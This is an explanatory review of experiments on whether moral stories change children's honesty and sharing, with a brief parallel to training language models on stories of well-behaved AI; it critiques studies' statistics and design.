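# Do moral stories change behaviour? Evidence from children, adults and language models

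## What would count as a story changing behaviour

A moral story is a narrative that someone tells or writes to convey a value. It can be a fable, a parable, a picture book, a television drama or a text that a computer generates on request. People have told moral stories for millennia, according to Larsen, Lee and Ganea (2018) in *Do storybooks with anthropomorphized animal characters promote prosocial behaviors in young children?*. Evidence about their effects is much more recent. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) tested three tales that parents and teachers commonly use to discourage lying, and described the effect of such stories on children's actual behaviour as "largely unexplored".

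Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, want a model to stay honest and careful in situations that nobody foresaw. Some train it on stories about AI systems that behave well, hoping it will behave well in other situations too. A parent with a picture book has much the same problem, because the book shows one character in one predicament and the child will meet thousands of others. Both need to know whether a story changes what its audience does, and how widely the change applies beyond the situation in the story.

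### From retelling a plot to acting on it

In a made-up picture book, Mina carries a basket of plums to the park, planning to eat them all. She meets Tomas, a boy she does not know, who has nothing. After some hesitation she gives him half, and they play until dark. A researcher reads the book to a five-year-old and wants to know whether the story had any effect on the child.

A researcher can most easily check whether the child can retell the plot. Retelling it shows only that the child remembers it, though a child who can't has probably taken little from the book. Stating the moral is harder, because the child has to draw a general rule, "you should share", from a story about plums, and some children will think the story is just about fruit. Next, the researcher can describe a new case, such as a boy who keeps all his crayons to himself, and ask whether that was all right. She can also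 ask what the child would do with crayons of her own. But the child gives up nothing by answering any of these questions, and many five-year-olds know which answer an adult wants to hear about sharing, whether or not they have read the book.

Acting is different because the child has to give something up. In a sharing task, a person receives stickers, money or something similar and may give some away. *Reading & Literacy Report Roundup* (Blad, 2017) describes one used by Larsen and colleagues, in which children aged four to six picked out ten stickers and had chances to share them. The first chance came before any reading, according to the University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin*, so the researchers could compare each child's sharing before and afterwards.

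If a child gives away four stickers ten minutes after hearing the story about Mina, that is behaviour, and it deserves more weight than any answer to a question. It is still modest evidence, because she is in the same room, the story is fresh in her mind, and she may simply want to please the adult who read it to her. The evidence would be much stronger if she shared a biscuit with a classmate some weeks later, with nobody from the study in sight. That is also the hardest evidence to collect, because somebody has to watch her without her connecting it with the book.

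One study can measure several of these outcomes. In a ten-minute session, Lee and colleagues checked that children had grasped the main plot points, asked them whether telling lies is OK, and then asked whether they had peeked at a forbidden toy. Kruse, Faller and Read (2020), in *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, likewise measured children's retelling of a sharing story separately from their sharing. The separation matters because a headline that a story "taught" children something could refer to any of these outcomes, and one can change without the others. A child can recite the moral and still keep every sticker, or might copy Mina without being able to say what the book was about, so whether a child can state the moral does not show whether their behaviour changed.

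### Near and far transfer

Psychologists use the term transfer for the effect of learning in one context on performance in another. Transfer is near when the new situation is much like the one in which the person learned the lesson, and far when it is very different. *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992) gives the example of a mechanic repairing a new model of car with a familiar engine design for near transfer, and a chess player applying the principle of controlling the centre of the board to politics for far transfer. For a child who has heard about Mina, giving a visitor some grapes would be near transfer. Giving the visitor stickers would be a little further, and taking turns on a swing would be further again, since there is nothing to divide. Giving up a free afternoon to help a neighbour move house would be far transfer.

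These distances are rough. Perkins and Salomon warn that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions without a strict measure, though they are confident that near transfer is much more likely than far transfer. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) replaces the single distance with nine dimensions, and therefore rejects any attempt to estimate one effect size for far transfer as a whole. In the sticker example, time, place, object and recipient can all vary separately. We can't say whether sharing stickers with a stranger on the same day is further transfer than sharing plums with a sibling a month later until we decide which of these differences matter.

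Perkins and Salomon also distinguish two routes to transfer. In "low road" transfer, a situation resembles earlier ones closely enough to trigger a well-practised response, as when a car driver finds the wheel and gear stick of a rented truck familiar. In "high road" transfer, the learner deliberately works out a general principle and looks for other places to apply it. Reading a picture book once gives a child no practice at sharing, so low-road transfer is unlikely unless the child already has the habit. High-road transfer is still possible, but it is demanding for a five-year-old. Because it depends on understanding a general principle, it is also the best reason to care whether children can state the moral, although that is a weak outcome by itself.

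### How a story might work

Researchers have proposed several compatible mechanisms, but these lead to different predictions about which stories should work and where the effect should show up.

The simplest way a story could change behaviour is through imitation. *Social Learning Theory* (Bandura, 1971) holds that an observer must notice what a model (the person being imitated) does, remember it, be capable of doing it, and have a reason to do it. Without a reason, a child can learn how Mina shared and still not share. Words and pictures can take the place of a live model, although Bandura expects words alone to hold attention less well and to be less useful to observers who lack conceptual skills. Imitation also depends heavily on what happens to the model. A child who sees Mina gain a friend should become more willing to share, and one who sees a greedy character punished should hold back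 from greed. Seeing a greedy character go unpunished should weaken the child's restraint, so on this account a story can do harm.

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) define "transportation" as absorption in a story, when a reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings all focus on its events. Absorbed readers should argue back less, experience the events as a little like their own lives, and grow attached to the characters. The more absorbed they are, the more their beliefs should shift towards the story, whether it is true or invented. A dull story should therefore have very little effect, even if its moral is good. Green and Brock measured readers' beliefs and their opinions of the characters, so showing that stories change behaviour requires separate evidence. Green and Appel (2024), restating the theory, include changes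 in behaviour among the outcomes it covers.

A third possibility is that stories give practice at social life. Mar and Oatley (2008), in *The Function of Fiction is the Abstraction and Simulation of Social Experience*, compare fiction to a computer model of the weather, because it leaves out most of the detail to show how the important parts interact. The reader simulates the events in her mind and feels some of what the characters feel. This should improve her empathy and her theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, want or feel, and she should be able to use both in situations quite unlike the plot. The moral hardly matters on this account, so a good story about a quarrel between sisters might do as much for sharing as Mina's story does. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, point out that one short reading cannot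 amount to training, and that any immediate benefit would have to come from something quicker, such as putting the reader in a frame of mind to think about people. If stories work through practice, their effect should build up over years of reading.

A story may also change behaviour by reminding people of a norm they already hold. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argue that norms guide action mainly when something has drawn attention to them. They distinguish norms about what most people do from norms about what most people approve of. In their first experiment, visitors to a hospital parking garage saw a stranger drop a handbill on a floor that was either clean or covered in litter. Cialdini and colleagues predicted that seeing this would discourage littering on the clean floor, because the single piece of paper would make people notice how clean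 everybody else had kept the place. If people simply imitated the stranger, the sight would encourage littering on either floor.

By the same logic, a version in which Mina selfishly keeps all her plums could prompt a child to share, provided the child already believes in sharing. No version should affect a child who doesn't. The effect should appear immediately and fade when the child's attention moves elsewhere. If this account is right, a story may not even be necessary. Mazar, Amir and Ariely asked adults to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read (method described in Medical Xpress, 2018). The adults then did a task on which they reported their own scores.

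### Comparing groups

If parents chose which book their child heard, those who picked the one about sharing might already talk about sharing at home, and their children might give away more stickers whichever book they heard. Random assignment removes this problem by using chance to decide which child hears which book. Any differences between the groups in generosity, age or mood before the story are then due to chance, and they tend to shrink as the groups grow.

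The comparison group should also hear a story, because ten minutes of friendly attention from an adult could by itself make a child more generous. Researchers therefore use a neutral control story, similar in length and delivery but without the lesson they are testing. Lee and colleagues used "The Tortoise and the Hare", and Larsen and colleagues used a book about seeds. What counts as neutral depends partly on how stories change behaviour. If Mar and Oatley are right, "The Tortoise and the Hare" gives children some social practice that a book about seeds does not.

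Studies often report results with two possible values, such as shared or did not share, as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. If 60 of 100 children share at least one sticker after hearing about Mina, and 40 of 100 do so after the book about seeds, the odds of sharing are 60 to 40 (1.5) in the first group and 40 to 60 (about 0.67) in the second. The odds ratio is therefore 2.25, but the story made children only one and a half times as likely to share (60 per cent against 40 per cent). Published papers often treat an odds ratio as if it showed how many times more or less likely an outcome was. Lee and colleagues, for example, turn one into a statement about how many "times less likely" children were to lie, so it helps to look for the percentages.

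When the outcome is an amount, the usual measure is the effect size g, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. The standard deviation, *s*, describes how widely individual children vary. With averages *M*₁ and *M*₂ and *N* children in total,

g = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s* × (1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9)).

If 20 children give away an average of four stickers after the sharing story, 20 others give away an average of three after the control story, and the standard deviation is 2.5, then g is 0.39. If the number of stickers given away follows a bell curve in each group, the average child in the sharing-story group would be more generous than about 65 per cent of the control group. By a common rule of thumb, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

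Either number is hard to interpret without its confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. A 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the 40 children above, the interval runs from roughly −0.23 to 1.02, so the book might have made them slightly meaner or much kinder. With 200 children in each group and the same averages, it narrows to between about 0.20 and 0.60. If the interval includes 0 for g, or 1 for an odds ratio, the story may have had no effect. But a small study that finds no significant difference often can't rule out a useful effect either.

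### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous collection of writing and adjust the numbers after each batch to improve its predictions. Some developers then add midtraining, which continues this process on a more selective collection. Later training produces the Assistant, the helpful character that a chat model presents to users. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of material chosen for a purpose. This material can include example conversations, which show the model how the Assistant should reply, and documents, which the model learns to predict word by word, as in pretraining. When the documents are machine-written articles or stories, the method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. In reinforcement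 learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can include stories at any stage that trains the model to predict text.

The outcomes for Mina's audience have rough equivalents in language models. A model can retell a story, state its moral, judge a dilemma and say what it would do. The closest equivalent to handing over stickers is a task in which the model controls something, such as an email account or a set of files, and has to act. Delay is harder to translate, because a model's parameters don't change once training stops. A closer parallel to the weeks after the reading is any training that developers do after the stories, which may weaken the stories' effects.

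## Experiments on honesty stories with children

Most experiments on honesty stories use the temptation-resistance task, in which an adult tells a child not to peek at a toy, leaves the child alone with it, and later asks whether the child peeked. A hidden camera records what the child does. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) traces this research back to Lee and colleagues, who tested 268 Canadian children aged 3 to 7.

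Each child sat with their back to a table. An experimenter put a toy on it, pressed a button to make it quack or meow, and asked the child to guess what it was. After two easy rounds, she said she had left a storybook in her car. She put a third toy on the table, told the child not to turn round, and went out for a minute. This toy played music from a greeting card, so nobody could identify it by ear. 198 children turned round and looked. Peeking was most common among the three-year-olds, at 88 per cent, and fell to about two-thirds among the six- and seven-year-olds.

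The experimenter, who did not know whether the child had peeked, came back, covered the toy and read a picture book aloud. Eighty-six children heard "The Tortoise and the Hare" as a control, and three other groups of about 60 children each heard a different moral story. In "Pinocchio", a puppet's nose grows whenever he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a real wolf arrives, and the wolf eats him. In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", young George admits to cutting down his father's tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth. The experimenter then asked whether it was OK to tell lies, got the child to agree to tell the truth, and asked whether they had peeked.

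The children had their chance to peek before they heard a story, so the story could not have prevented it. The experiment could only test whether children who had already broken a rule would admit it, so the main comparison left out the 70 children who had not peeked.

Lee and colleagues had expected all three moral stories to help. Lee told Madhusoodanan (2014), in *How George Washington Can Inspire Honesty In Kids*, that he thought "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" would have the most impact, because the punishment for lying in it is death. Only the Washington story differed reliably in effect from the control story (odds ratio 3.13, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.42 to 6.92). "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" and "Pinocchio" did not. Age did not reliably affect whether the children lied.

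### What an odds ratio of three amounts to

In its press release, *Stories that motivate children to be honest* (2014), McGill University said that children who heard the Washington story were three times more likely to tell the truth than those who heard "other stories". This misstates the comparison, because the odds ratio of 3.13 compares the Washington story with "The Tortoise and the Hare" alone. It also misstates the size of the effect, because it treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities.

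Sai and colleagues put the share of peekers who told the truth after the control story at around 30 per cent. Lee and colleagues wrote that the Washington story, in which George is praised for confessing, reduced lying by about 18 per cent. If that means percentage points, about 48 per cent told the truth after the Washington story (Sai and colleagues give 50 per cent) and 52 per cent lied, compared with 70 per cent after the control story. Children who heard the Washington story were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to tell the truth and about a quarter less likely to lie.

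These percentages don't fit the published odds ratio of 3.13 very well. Truth-telling rates of 48 and 30 per cent correspond to odds of 0.92 and 0.43, which gives a ratio of 2.15. With the lower rate at 30 per cent, the Washington group would have needed to reach 57 per cent to produce a ratio of 3.13. The published ratio comes from a model that adjusted for age, but age was barely related to lying, so the adjustment is unlikely to explain the gap.

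The discrepancy matters because the result is close to the borderline of statistical significance. With Lee and colleagues' reported margin of error, an odds ratio of 2.15 would have an interval of about 0.98 to 4.7, which just includes 1. If the Washington figure was really 50 per cent, the interval would run from 1.07 to 5.1 and would just exclude 1. Lee and colleagues published the rates as a bar chart, and a change of one or two percentage points is enough to determine whether the interval includes 1.

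How many children would it take to detect a rise from 30 to 48 per cent? Researchers usually plan for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With truth-telling rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their average *p̄*, each of two equal groups needs roughly

n = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

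peekers. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. Putting in 0.30, 0.48 and 0.39 gives (1.352 + 0.569)² / 0.0324, or about 114 peekers per group.

Lee and colleagues had 198 peekers across four groups. If children peeked equally often in every group, there were about 64 peekers in the control group and 45 in each of the others, which gives roughly a fifty-fifty chance of detecting an 18-point difference. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" may therefore have helped a little without the experiment detecting it. The Washington estimate is probably too high, because only large differences reach significance in a small experiment, so significant differences tend to be overestimates.

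### Was it the happy ending?

Lee and colleagues suspected that the Washington story worked because George benefits from being honest. They read 60 more children a version in which George denies cutting down the tree. His father finds out, takes away his axe and tells him he is disappointed. After this story, rates of truth-telling did not differ reliably from the control. Lee and colleagues concluded that stressing the rewards of honesty may work better than stressing the negative consequences of lying.

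But the new version removed the example of a confession as well as the praise, because George lies in it instead of confessing as he does in the original. Lee and colleagues also compared these 60 children with groups from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning children to the two versions. And they reported no direct test of one version against the other. One story can differ reliably from a control while a second does not, even when the two are almost equally effective.

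*Promoting Honesty* (Talwar, Yachison and Leduc, 2016) directly compared positive and negative stories in an experiment on lying for somebody else. Before an adult questioned them about an accidental wrongdoing, children heard a story about the benefits of honesty, one about the costs of lying, or a neutral one. Most didn't mention the incident at first. When the adult asked direct questions, children who had heard about the benefits of honesty told the truth more often than either of the other groups, which did not differ from each other. This is better evidence for positive stories than the result from changing the ending of the Washington story. The children who lied also understood truths and lies better, on average, than those who didn't, so understanding what a lie is did not stop them from lying.

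To separate the effect of confession from that of praise, Evans and Talwar (2024), in *Encouraging Honesty*, tested 229 Canadian children aged 3 to 8. Brock University's *Brock research provides tips to reduce children's lying* (2024) describes the stories. In one, a character breaks a window with a bouncy ball and confesses. In another, the character does not confess, but the character's mother says she would be pleased to hear the truth. The full version included the confession, the mother's encouragement and her praise. Children in every age group were most likely to admit peeking after hearing the full version. According to Sai and colleagues, though, only about 35 per cent of those children told the truth, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of those who heard only the confession. If the combination is what matters, the altered Washington story failed because it had neither a confession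 nor praise, and its failure is weak evidence about the effect of punishment.

The instructions are a more serious problem for the original experiment. After the Washington story, the experimenter said she wanted the child "to be like George Washington in the story" and tell the truth. After the other two moral stories, she asked the child not to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf. She asked children in the control group only to tell the truth. Because the instructions differed along with the stories, nobody can tell from the results how much of the difference came from the stories. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the Washington story alone. They also described the procedure for the altered story as identical in every other way. If the request was the same too, the experimenter asked those children to be like a boy who had just lied to his father.

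Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty*, tested 383 children aged 3 to 6. Positive stories increased confessions only when the experimenter encouraged the children to be like the protagonist. Ding and colleagues point out that children often find it hard to work out how a story's lesson applies to real life. When an adult asks a child to be like George Washington, the child no longer has to work out that a story about a chopped-down tree also applies to a forbidden toy.

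The experiment could not show much benefit from reminding children that lying is wrong, because the experimenter asked every child whether it was OK to tell lies, including the control children, who had heard "The Tortoise and the Hare". If "Pinocchio" works mainly by bringing a familiar rule to mind, the control children had already had the same reminder.

### Repeating the experiment elsewhere

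Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Lee and colleagues' experiment, with the same stories and wording and children of the same ages. *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour* (Liang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) is the closest. It used three of the four stories and almost identical instructions, but tested 160 Chinese children aged 7 to 11. After the Washington story, 79 per cent of the children were honest, compared with 43 per cent after "The Tortoise and the Hare".

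This apparently very large effect may not be due entirely to the story, because Liang, Wang and Zhou counted children who had never peeked at the toy as honest. These children had resisted peeking before they heard a story, so if more of them happened to be in the Washington group, that group would look more honest even if the story had no effect. The figures for "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" also differ between parts of the paper, which makes that comparison hard to use. Among the 11-year-olds, nearly 90 per cent of the control group were honest, which left little room for improvement.

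Liang, Wang and Zhou also gave 50 children the version in which George lies and loses his axe. Sixty per cent were honest, 17 points more than with the control story and about halfway between the control and the original. The researchers treated this as no effect, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 times in 100. But a gain of that size in a group of 50 is not good evidence that the punishing ending doesn't work.

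Sai and colleagues ran a conceptual replication, which tests the same claim with different materials or people. They wrote stories about figures from Chinese tradition for five- and six-year-olds. In the positive story, Guo Moruo picks his uncle's flowers, confesses and is praised. In the negative one, Sima Guang lies to his father about having found an easier way to peel walnuts, and his father punishes him. The control story is about a man who gets up early to practise with his sword. The researchers did not ask the children to be like any of the characters.

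All 108 children peeked. Three of the 36 in the control group confessed, as did five of the 36 who heard about Sima Guang and 13 of the 36 who heard the positive story, about Guo Moruo. The odds ratio for the positive story against the control is 6.22, with an interval from 1.59 to 24.31. This is the best evidence that a story can work without a request to copy its hero, but it conflicts with what Ding and colleagues found, and the difference is only ten confessions. Sai and colleagues chose their group size by assuming that the odds ratio of about 3.1 from the Canadian experiment was accurate. If the true confession rates were 30 and 48 per cent, groups of 36 would detect the difference only about one time in three.

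Two other studies found less benefit. In Romania, Butean, Buta and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories and Young Children's Confession of Misdeeds*, tested 296 children aged 3 to 6, and neither positive nor negative stories increased confessions, according to Sai and colleagues. In Singapore, a version of the Washington story helped children aged 3 to 4 but not those aged 5 to 6, according to the National University of Singapore's *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children's honesty?* (2025). The researchers there also varied whether George was a boy or an animal. In their control story, George cuts down the tree but doesn't confess. This is a stricter comparison than a fable about a race, because it keeps the plot and removes only the honesty and its reward. Sai and colleagues attribute the lack of effect at ages 5 to 6 to this control story, since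 many of the older children who heard it confessed too. Perhaps hearing about a misdeed is enough to prompt some children to confess, even if the character doesn't.

The results from Turkey are the hardest to reconcile with the others. Aydin (2024), in *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?*, tested 176 children aged 4 to 5 and found that "Pinocchio" worked best. Only 28 per cent lied after hearing it, against 62 per cent of the control group, which heard no story. After the story about rewarded honesty, 50 per cent lied, which was not reliably different from the control group. The table shows the percentage of children who told the truth in each of the four experiments.

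| Experiment | Children | Control | Honesty rewarded | Lying punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Canada, 3–7 | about 30 | about 48 | no reliable difference from control |
| Sai and colleagues | China, 5–6 | 8 | 36 | 14 |
| Liang, Wang and Zhou | China, 7–11 | 43 | 79 | 60 (altered Washington) |
| Aydin | Turkey, 4–5 | 38 (no story) | 50 | 72 ("Pinocchio"), 56 ("The Boy Who Cried Wolf") |

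Stories about rewarded honesty did better than the control in all four experiments, by 12 to 37 points. Results for stories about punished lying were much less consistent. The usual conclusion that cautionary tales have no effect rests mostly on differences too small for these experiments to detect, and the Turkish children who heard "Pinocchio" are a clear exception to it.

One likely reason for the exception is that Aydin told the stories before the guessing game, so a frightening story could have stopped some children from peeking. Children who didn't peek had nothing to lie about, but Aydin reports no separate figure for peeking and counts all 176 children as either truth-tellers or liars. Some of the apparent honesty may therefore be obedience, which would still be useful to a parent but is a different effect.

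Aydin suggests two other explanations. Small children may pay most attention to visible, immediate consequences like a growing nose, and Turkish parents and teachers often mention Pinocchio when they talk about lying. Butean (2020), in *Deception and attitudes toward deception*, asked 59 Romanian parents about untrue things they told their own children. The most common, at 78 per cent, was that lying would make the child's nose grow.

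### Simpler ways to get the truth

Parents may be able to get a child to confess without a story, by saying that the truth would make them happy. Talwar, Arruda and Yachison, in *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015), found that such appeals increased truth-telling. They also tested appeals to the child's own standards, and children who heard these lied less when they did not expect punishment than when they did.

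This suggests that the Washington story may encourage children to confess by reassuring them about how the adult will react, without teaching them anything about honesty in general. A child who has just peeked wants to know how much trouble a confession would bring. The adult who is about to question them has read them a story in which a boy confesses to something worse and his father is delighted, so the child may conclude that this adult probably won't be angry. Children get no such reassurance from "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which the boy never confesses and is eaten at the end.

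In a second study, again with five- and six-year-olds, Sai and colleagues tested whether stating the reassurance outright would work as well as a story. When the experimenter only said she would be happy if the child told the truth, 5 of 35 peekers confessed. When she said it after the Guo Moruo story, 13 of 35 (37 per cent) did, practically the same as the 36 per cent who had confessed after the story alone in the first study. The story therefore did more than the reassurance, which added nothing to the story's effect. However, the children who heard only the reassurance had less time between peeking and the question, so Sai and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with a neutral story to fill that time.

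Promises seem to work better for older children. In their other study, with 301 children, Evans and Talwar found that promising to tell the truth increased honesty only at ages 7 to 8. At ages 3 to 4, making children more aware of themselves increased honesty. The children looked in a mirror, pointed to parts of their face and stated their name, grade or age. The Tribune reports that promising usually reduces lying by 20 to 30 per cent from the age of five, and suggests that preschoolers may not fully understand what a promise is.

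In an experiment with 8- to 16-year-olds described by the British Psychological Society, discussing morality without asking for a promise did very little to reduce lying. At first, 82 per cent of those who had peeked at some answers lied about it, and 79 per cent still did after the discussion. Liars who also promised to tell the truth were "eight times as likely" to change their answer, but fewer than a third of them did so, because only about 4 per cent of the liars in the comparison group had changed theirs.

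In the Canadian story experiment, every child agreed to tell the truth before answering, which is close to a promise. Any effect of the Washington story was therefore in addition to any effect of that agreement. Sai and colleagues did not ask for such an agreement in their first study, which may partly explain why only 8 per cent of their control group confessed, compared with about 30 per cent in Canada.

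A promise made beforehand can also reduce peeking. Mindful's *Three Research-Backed Ways to Help Your Child Value Honesty* describes an experiment in which some children had to repeat "I will not turn around and peek at the toy". They were less likely to peek than children who only heard the rule or answered "OK", and those who did peek waited longer first.

As of late 2026, no review or meta-analysis appears to have compared stories with promises, appeals and the other techniques. Evans and Talwar tested promises in one study and stories in another, with different children, so their results don't compare the two directly. Based on the available figures, a good story and a promise have roughly similar effects, and the better choice probably depends on the child's age.

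All these methods work less well when lying is rewarded. In *Temporary, inconsistent, and null effects of a moral story and instruction*, Sauter and colleagues (2020) used the story and instruction from the Canadian experiment with children who were rewarded for lying about their answers to maths problems. Some children became more honest for a while, some did so inconsistently, and some didn't change. Rewarding accurate reports worked consistently. The finding that some effects were temporary is also rare evidence on how long they last, because Lee and colleagues, and later Sai and colleagues, asked their question within minutes of finishing the story.

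## Experiments on sharing stories with children

Children can share different amounts, so researchers can measure how much each child's generosity changes after a story. The temptation-resistance task used in most honesty experiments shows only whether a child admits to peeking.

Larsen and colleagues gave 96 Canadian children ten stickers each and let them share some with children who were not taking part. An adult then read each child one of three books, with a third of the children hearing each. One was *Little Raccoon Learns to Share*, a picture book by Mary Packard about a selfish raccoon who worries that her friends will want some of the berries she has picked. The second book told the same story with human characters, and the third was about seeds. Afterwards the children received new stickers and could share again.

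Children who heard the human version gave away more stickers the second time than the first, while those who heard about the raccoon or about seeds gave away fewer.

### Why the fall in the control group matters

Children probably gave fewer stickers after the book about seeds because they were being asked a second time, and may have felt they had already given enough. The book itself is very unlikely to have made them selfish. *Human Book Characters May Be Better Than Animals for Teaching Moral Lessons* (Blad, 2017) quotes the researchers as describing a "general tendency to decrease prosocial giving the second time".

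Suppose, with invented numbers, that children in all three groups start by giving away three stickers. The seeds group then gives two, the raccoon group two and the human group four. Without its story, the human group would probably have dropped to two like the seeds group, so the story's effect is two stickers. The raccoon story's effect is zero, because the seeds group's giving fell by the same amount. Comparing each group only with its own starting point would make the human story appear to add one sticker and the raccoon story appear to reduce giving by one.

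Giving fell after both the animal story and the control story, so the experiment showed only that this animal story did not prevent a decline that happened anyway. The paper's abstract obscures this by saying that reading the animal story "decreased" giving, although the same sentence reports a decrease after the control story. A parent could easily conclude that animal stories make children meaner. The University of Toronto's announcement also overstated the result by recommending human characters for "lessons like telling the truth and sharing", when the experiment measured only sharing. According to Kara (2023), in *Learning from Storybooks*, Ding and colleagues compared human characters with an elephant in stories about honesty and found no difference.

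Russell and Cain (2022) point out in *The Animals in Moral Tales* that Larsen and colleagues analysed only the children who could answer questions about the story. This is another weakness in the comparison, because the children were assigned books at random but then selected by whether they passed the questions. If the raccoon story was harder to follow, the children who passed after hearing it may have differed slightly from those who passed after hearing the human version.

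### Do the characters need to be human?

The answer would matter to anyone buying books for a nursery. *Animals on Screen*, a 2026 paper on preschool television, cites a count of more than 1,000 children's storybooks, 48.5 per cent of which had an animal as a central character.

Patricia Ganea, who led the Toronto research, thinks that many children don't see animals in clothes as similar to themselves and so don't apply the lesson. (Researchers have reported something comparable in language models, called the affinity effect, in which a model takes on traits more readily from characters who resemble the persona it is presenting.) Her team found some evidence for this explanation when they showed children pictures of the characters and asked questions such as whether one sleeps in a barn or a house. Most children treated the dressed animals as animals, and the more human a child thought them,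 the more stickers that child gave away after the raccoon story. But the children weren't randomly assigned to see the animals as human, and those who did may have differed in other ways, such as by being more imaginative or listening more closely.

Russell and Cain tried to repeat the finding with different children and better-matched books. In the Toronto experiment, the seeds book differed from the other two in its plot, pictures and characters as well as its lesson. Russell and Cain instead made four versions of the raccoon book. Two were about sharing, one with animals and one with humans. The other two kept the pictures and nearly all the words but changed the theme to being busy. The selfish heroine whose favourite word was "mine" became an active one whose favourite word was "busy".

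They read these stories to 179 children aged 3 to 7 at six rural schools in north-west England, mostly in poorer areas. The children in Larsen and colleagues' study came from better-off families and were recruited through a city university or a science centre. The English children put the stickers they wanted to keep in one envelope and those they wanted to give away in another, while the researcher looked away. She told them that neither school staff nor other children would know who had shared. Between hearing the story and the second round of sharing, each child retold it using a wordless copy of the book.

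All four groups gave away more stickers the second time. The increase was 0.98 stickers after the human sharing story, 0.48 after the animal busy story, 0.45 after the animal sharing story and 0.22 after the human busy story. Russell and Cain found no reliable effect of using human rather than animal characters, or of combining human characters with a sharing theme.

The human sharing story had an advantage of about three-quarters of a sticker over the human busy story, but individual children varied so much that this amounts to a g of only about 0.25. With about 45 children in each group, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.67. The true effect could therefore be zero or large enough to matter to a teacher, so this result doesn't prove that the human sharing story did nothing.

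The evidence on whether a sharing theme affects giving, regardless of the characters used, is no better. A thesis also called *The Animals in Moral Tales* (Russell, Cain and Wang, 2023) describes the analyses in more detail. Two of the three main analyses found no effect of theme. The third found a barely statistically significant effect, which the thesis presents as more giving after the sharing stories. The raw averages also show more giving, but the estimate in the analysis is negative, which means less giving under the thesis's own coding, so this result shouldn't count as support for either conclusion.

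In the English experiment, giving also did not fall after a neutral story, so the tendency to give less the second time is less general than Larsen and colleagues supposed. Russell and Cain suggest that the children were in a good mood because they had just received stickers, a story, praise and an adult's undivided attention during the school day. The youngest children changed most. Those aged 3 to 4 gave an average of 1.82 stickers before the story and 3.67 after it, whichever book they had heard, while the average for those aged 6 to 7 fell from 2.40 to 2.04. If the researchers had tested only the sharing book, and only with the youngest children, they might have reported that it doubled giving.

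Kara's experiment at Boğaziçi University in Turkey has this gap, because every child heard a story with a lesson. She tested 78 six-year-olds with three versions of the raccoon book: one with human characters, one with animals, and one with imaginary creatures that had features such as five eyes and three legs. For 42 of the children, she measured sharing, waited a week, read the book and measured sharing again. The other 36 did everything in one session, as in Toronto, and then had another chance to share a week later without hearing the story again. The table shows the average number of stickers children gave away before and after the story in the English and Turkish experiments.

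| Experiment | Human characters | Animal characters | Imaginary creatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, sharing story | 2.41 → 3.39 | 1.84 → 2.30 | not tested |
| England, busy story | 2.11 → 2.33 | 1.64 → 2.11 | not tested |
| Turkey, story a week after first sharing | 3.40 → 5.53 | 2.31 → 2.69 | 2.00 → 1.93 |
| Turkey, all in one session | 1.83 → 2.67 | 2.08 → 2.00 | 2.08 → 1.83 |
| Turkey, same children a week later | 1.83 → 4.00 | 2.08 → 2.70 | 2.08 → 2.58 |

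Among the sharing stories, the version with human characters produced the largest rise every time. The differences between versions were statistically significant in both comparisons that spanned a week (p = 0.020 and p = 0.047) but not within the single session (p = 0.18), which copied the Toronto procedure. Kara thinks the second request came too soon, because many of those children told her they had already shared. That is plausible, but each average in the table's Turkish rows comes from only 12 to 15 children. Testing the same idea three times also requires a stricter threshold, a p-value below about 0.017, which neither of the significant results meets.

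Kara also measured helping and honesty, after separate stories about each. To measure helping, she dropped some pencils and watched whether the child picked them up. To measure honesty, she had the child take a quiz of mostly very hard questions, and the program cut out while Kara was away. She came back, said the computer had recorded enough points to win a balloon, and asked whether that was right. The type of character made no reliable difference to either behaviour.

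Kara reports that both helping and honesty improved after the stories, and takes this as a sign that storybooks promote good behaviour in general. The figures can't support that. She left out the eight children who had helped straight away the first time and the seven who had already told the truth about the quiz. The 71 children remaining in the honesty analysis had all lied the first time, so as a group they could improve but not get worse. Forty-four of them told the truth the second time, which is a lot. But the same computer had failed at the same point both times, which may have made some children suspicious, and without a control story we can't know how many would have told the truth anyway.

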